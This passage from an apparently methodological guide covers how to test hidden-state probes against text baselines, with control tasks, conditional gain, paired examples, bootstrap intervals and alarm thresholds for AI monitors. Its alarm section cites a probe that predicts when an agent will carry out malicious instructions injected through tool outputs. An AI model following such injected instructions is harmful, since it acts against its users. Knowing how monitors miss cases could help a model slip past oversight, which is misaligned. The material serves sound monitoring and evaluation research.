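Simple text features also benefit from tuning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used eleven text features, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, to predict whether long mathematical reasoning had led to the right answer. Boosted decision trees predicted this better from the features than logistic regression did. The trees scored 0.78 on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 on an 8-billion-parameter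 one, while the probe scored 0.81 on both.

Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance to credit the hidden states only if the probe beat the strongest baseline by at least 0.05. The probe's lead was statistically significant but smaller than that. Setting the margin beforehand is an easy way to avoid basing a large claim on a small but real difference.

Picking the best layer on the test data also favours the probe. Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines, and warns that this alone would produce a slightly positive margin even if the hidden states held no signal. Choosing the layer on validation data avoids the problem.

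### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself, even if the hidden states do not represent the label in any simple way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their real task was to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined

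selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was barely better at the real task but far better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

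More recent work designs the control to test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a hidden state out of a chain of thought will help the model answer. Success depends partly on how early in the reasoning the state comes from, so the control shuffles labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat their controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another, so position alone does not explain their scores.

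An evaluation could apply the same idea to a correctness probe by shuffling the labels among the answers to each question. A probe trained and tested on the shuffled labels could succeed only by detecting which questions are hard.

A control task cannot replace a text-only baseline, because a selective probe may still be detecting the length of the answer. Control task results can also be hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.5% on the random labels. That score would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe rather than the representation.

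### The gain from hidden states

The gain in step 5 is the added value that conditional probing measures. Hewitt and colleagues write it as

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the detector's score, B holds the baseline's features, φ(X) is the hidden state for a text X, and 0 is a list of zeros that keeps the two inputs the same size.

The joint detector needs care because thousands of hidden-state numbers can outweigh a few text features. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of text features. In one dataset the text features kept about 0.01% of the weight, and the joint detector scored the same as the probe alone. The reported gain was therefore only the difference between the probe's score and the text features' score.

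Li and colleagues avoided this by training a separate classifier on each source of information, then a final classifier on the resulting scores. Their baseline combined five sources: which answer the model gave, the form of the answer, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between samples. A classifier on the hidden states supplied one more score. They also checked whether the combined baseline was more than 0.02 worse than any of its parts, since a badly combined baseline would make the hidden states look more useful than they are. The table shows AUROCs on the catalogue-number task and on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

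| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The hidden states scored higher on catalogue numbers than on multiple choice but added less to the baseline there, partly because the baseline had left little room for improvement. For Qwen, they added 0.002 on catalogue numbers and 0.029 on multiple choice, but closed a similar share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, about 14% and 16%.

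The gain also depends on how much text the baseline receives. Llama often explained its choice on the multiple-choice questions, but the baseline in the table used only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline rose to 0.769 and the gain fell to 0.039, so about a third of the original gain had come from visible text missing from the baseline. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the baseline, the hidden states alone, the joint detector and the gain together.

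### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has a model answer 500 questions four times each, and 600 of the 2,000 answers are wrong. She splits the data by question, gives every trained detector the same labels, and gets these AUROCs:

| Detector | AUROC (invented) |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.70 |
| Question only | 0.75 |
| Output log-probability | 0.77 |
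| Judge model | 0.84 |
| Probe on another model's hidden states | 0.86 |
| Probe on the tested model's hidden states | 0.87 |
| Trained text classifier | 0.88 |
| Text classifier and probe together | 0.89 |

The trained text classifier scores slightly higher than the probe, and adding the probe to it raises the score by only 0.01. Reporting answer length as the only baseline would hide this, because the probe beats answer length by 0.17.

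To find out whether that 0.01 could be noise, she draws 500 questions at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all four answers to each. She recomputes the difference between the two AUROCs, then repeats the whole process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences run from −0.004 to 0.024, so the true gain may be zero. If she had drawn individual answers instead, the interval might have been 0.002 to 0.018, which would have been too narrow because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

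She then pairs right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scores the right answer as safer in 58% of pairs and the text classifier in 59%, so both mostly detect which questions are hard.

The probe may still be worth using because it is nearly as accurate as the text classifier and needs very little extra computation if the model is already running. But her results give no good reason to think it catches errors that a text classifier would miss.

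### Pairs and misleading wording

Paired examples can also test for shortcuts other than difficulty. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) keeps a piece of evidence fixed and changes only the question about it. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both versions correctly, so a detector that relies on whether the evidence sounds favourable or unfavourable fails. The paper computes confidence intervals by resampling whole pairs.

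A researcher can also write examples whose wording points to the wrong label. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured but Silent* for a task unrelated to lies or errors. Their probes predicted whether a request to an AI agent needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. In one misleading request, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the agent needs to look up the current stock, but the answer is in the request.

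On 920 ordinary requests, probes on four models got all three labels right 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 86% for the best text classifier. On 220 misleading requests, the probes scored 58% to 62%, while three text classifiers, two based on words and one on sentence embeddings, scored 36% to 39%. The probes' lead over the best text classifier was about 7 to 9 points on the ordinary requests and 20 to 24 points on the misleading ones.

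This is good evidence that the probes do more than match words. But their scores also fell by more than 30 points, so they still depended heavily on wording or on something that changed with it. The text still contained the answers. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled each candidate request without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only those that passed this check. Choo and colleagues did not test a judge model or a fine-tuned text model on the misleading set, and a good one might have beaten the probes.

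For lie detectors, the equivalent tests are to delete the text that reveals the lie, or to compare a lie and a true statement that have the same wording. A probe that passes the misleading-wording test could still fail both.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will carry out malicious instructions it encounters in the output of its tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

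A false-alarm rate has to be measured over the unit that a person will review. Suppose a monitor scores ten steps in every task, and each harmless step has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm. Then about 40% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will raise at least one alarm. To keep false alarms to 5% of tasks, the monitor needs a much stricter threshold, and it will catch fewer real cases.

Setting a strict threshold also takes more data than many studies have. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most α, a researcher needs at least

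n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless cases, even if she sets the threshold at the highest score among them. That is 59 cases for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate. Gao had only 23 in one experiment and therefore set no threshold at all, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

The harmless cases should also resemble real use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a linear probe's threshold to allow 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions. With Llama 2, the same threshold flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. They recommend reporting the false-alarm rate on realistic traffic and the detection rate for each type of attack, with AUROC as a secondary measure.

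### Is a strong judge an unfair baseline?

A probe can lose to a much larger judge even if the hidden states contain exactly the information that the researcher says they do.

An evaluation should include a strong judge that reads only the text, and describe it carefully. Someone choosing a monitor can use that judge, so they need to know whether the probe improves on it. A researcher who wants to know whether the probe uses a model's computation efficiently can add a judge the same size as the tested model, or ask the tested model about its own answer. If the probe beats the same-size judge but loses to the strong one, the information is in the text but easier to get from the hidden states.

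The comparison can also be unfair to the judge if the probe gets more labelled examples. Choo and colleagues trained their probes on 1,600 labelled requests but gave the prompted models only four examples. The prompted models got 54% to 69% of the ordinary requests fully right, while a word-count classifier trained on the full data got 83%. Much of the gap between the probes and the prompted models may therefore come from training rather than from knowledge that the models failed to express.

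### Does the full list cost too much?

Most of the baselines on this list need little computing, including length, question-only classifiers and word counts. Output probabilities also add little, because the model produces them in the same run as its hidden states. A strong judge, a fine-tuned text model and a second model's hidden states need the most computing.

A researcher can run those on a sample. With 250 right and 250 wrong answers to different questions, an AUROC near 0.87 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.10 between a judge and a probe, but not a difference of 0.01. She can also start with the baselines that take the least compute and stop early. If a word-count classifier catches everything that the probe catches, she can reject a claim of hidden knowledge without running a judge.

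Some of this work is unavoidable. The essay *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that probes let researchers use a model's internals without understanding them, but that the effort saved must go into validation instead. A probe for lies is easy to train, and most of the work is in showing that it detects lies rather than the prompt that elicited them. The essay argues that probes are much easier to justify for detecting jailbreaks, where researchers can use the output text to check whether the detector was right.

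### The minimum for each claim

Gao separates claims by the evidence they need. A good score on new examples shows only that a probe can extract the label. A researcher who claims that hidden states improve prediction also needs a competitive baseline that uses the text available at the same moment. A researcher who claims to have a working alarm needs a threshold that was set in advance and still works on new data. None of Gao's four test settings met the standard for an alarm.

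The table applies a similar division to the claims that researchers usually make for probes.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The probe is cheaper | A judge or text classifier at the same false-alarm rate, with the compute for each. If the model is not already running, the probe's cost includes running it |
| The probe improves accuracy | Question-only, surface-feature and output-probability baselines, a text classifier trained on the same labels, a tuned judge, and the joint gain with its interval, on both familiar and new data |
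| The probe reveals hidden knowledge | Everything needed for accuracy, plus another model's hidden states, a test with the revealing text removed or identical, and evidence for the labels from outside the text that the detectors receive |

A study that makes only the first claim can skip most of the listed baselines, as long as the probe's detection rate holds on the prompts it will screen in deployment.
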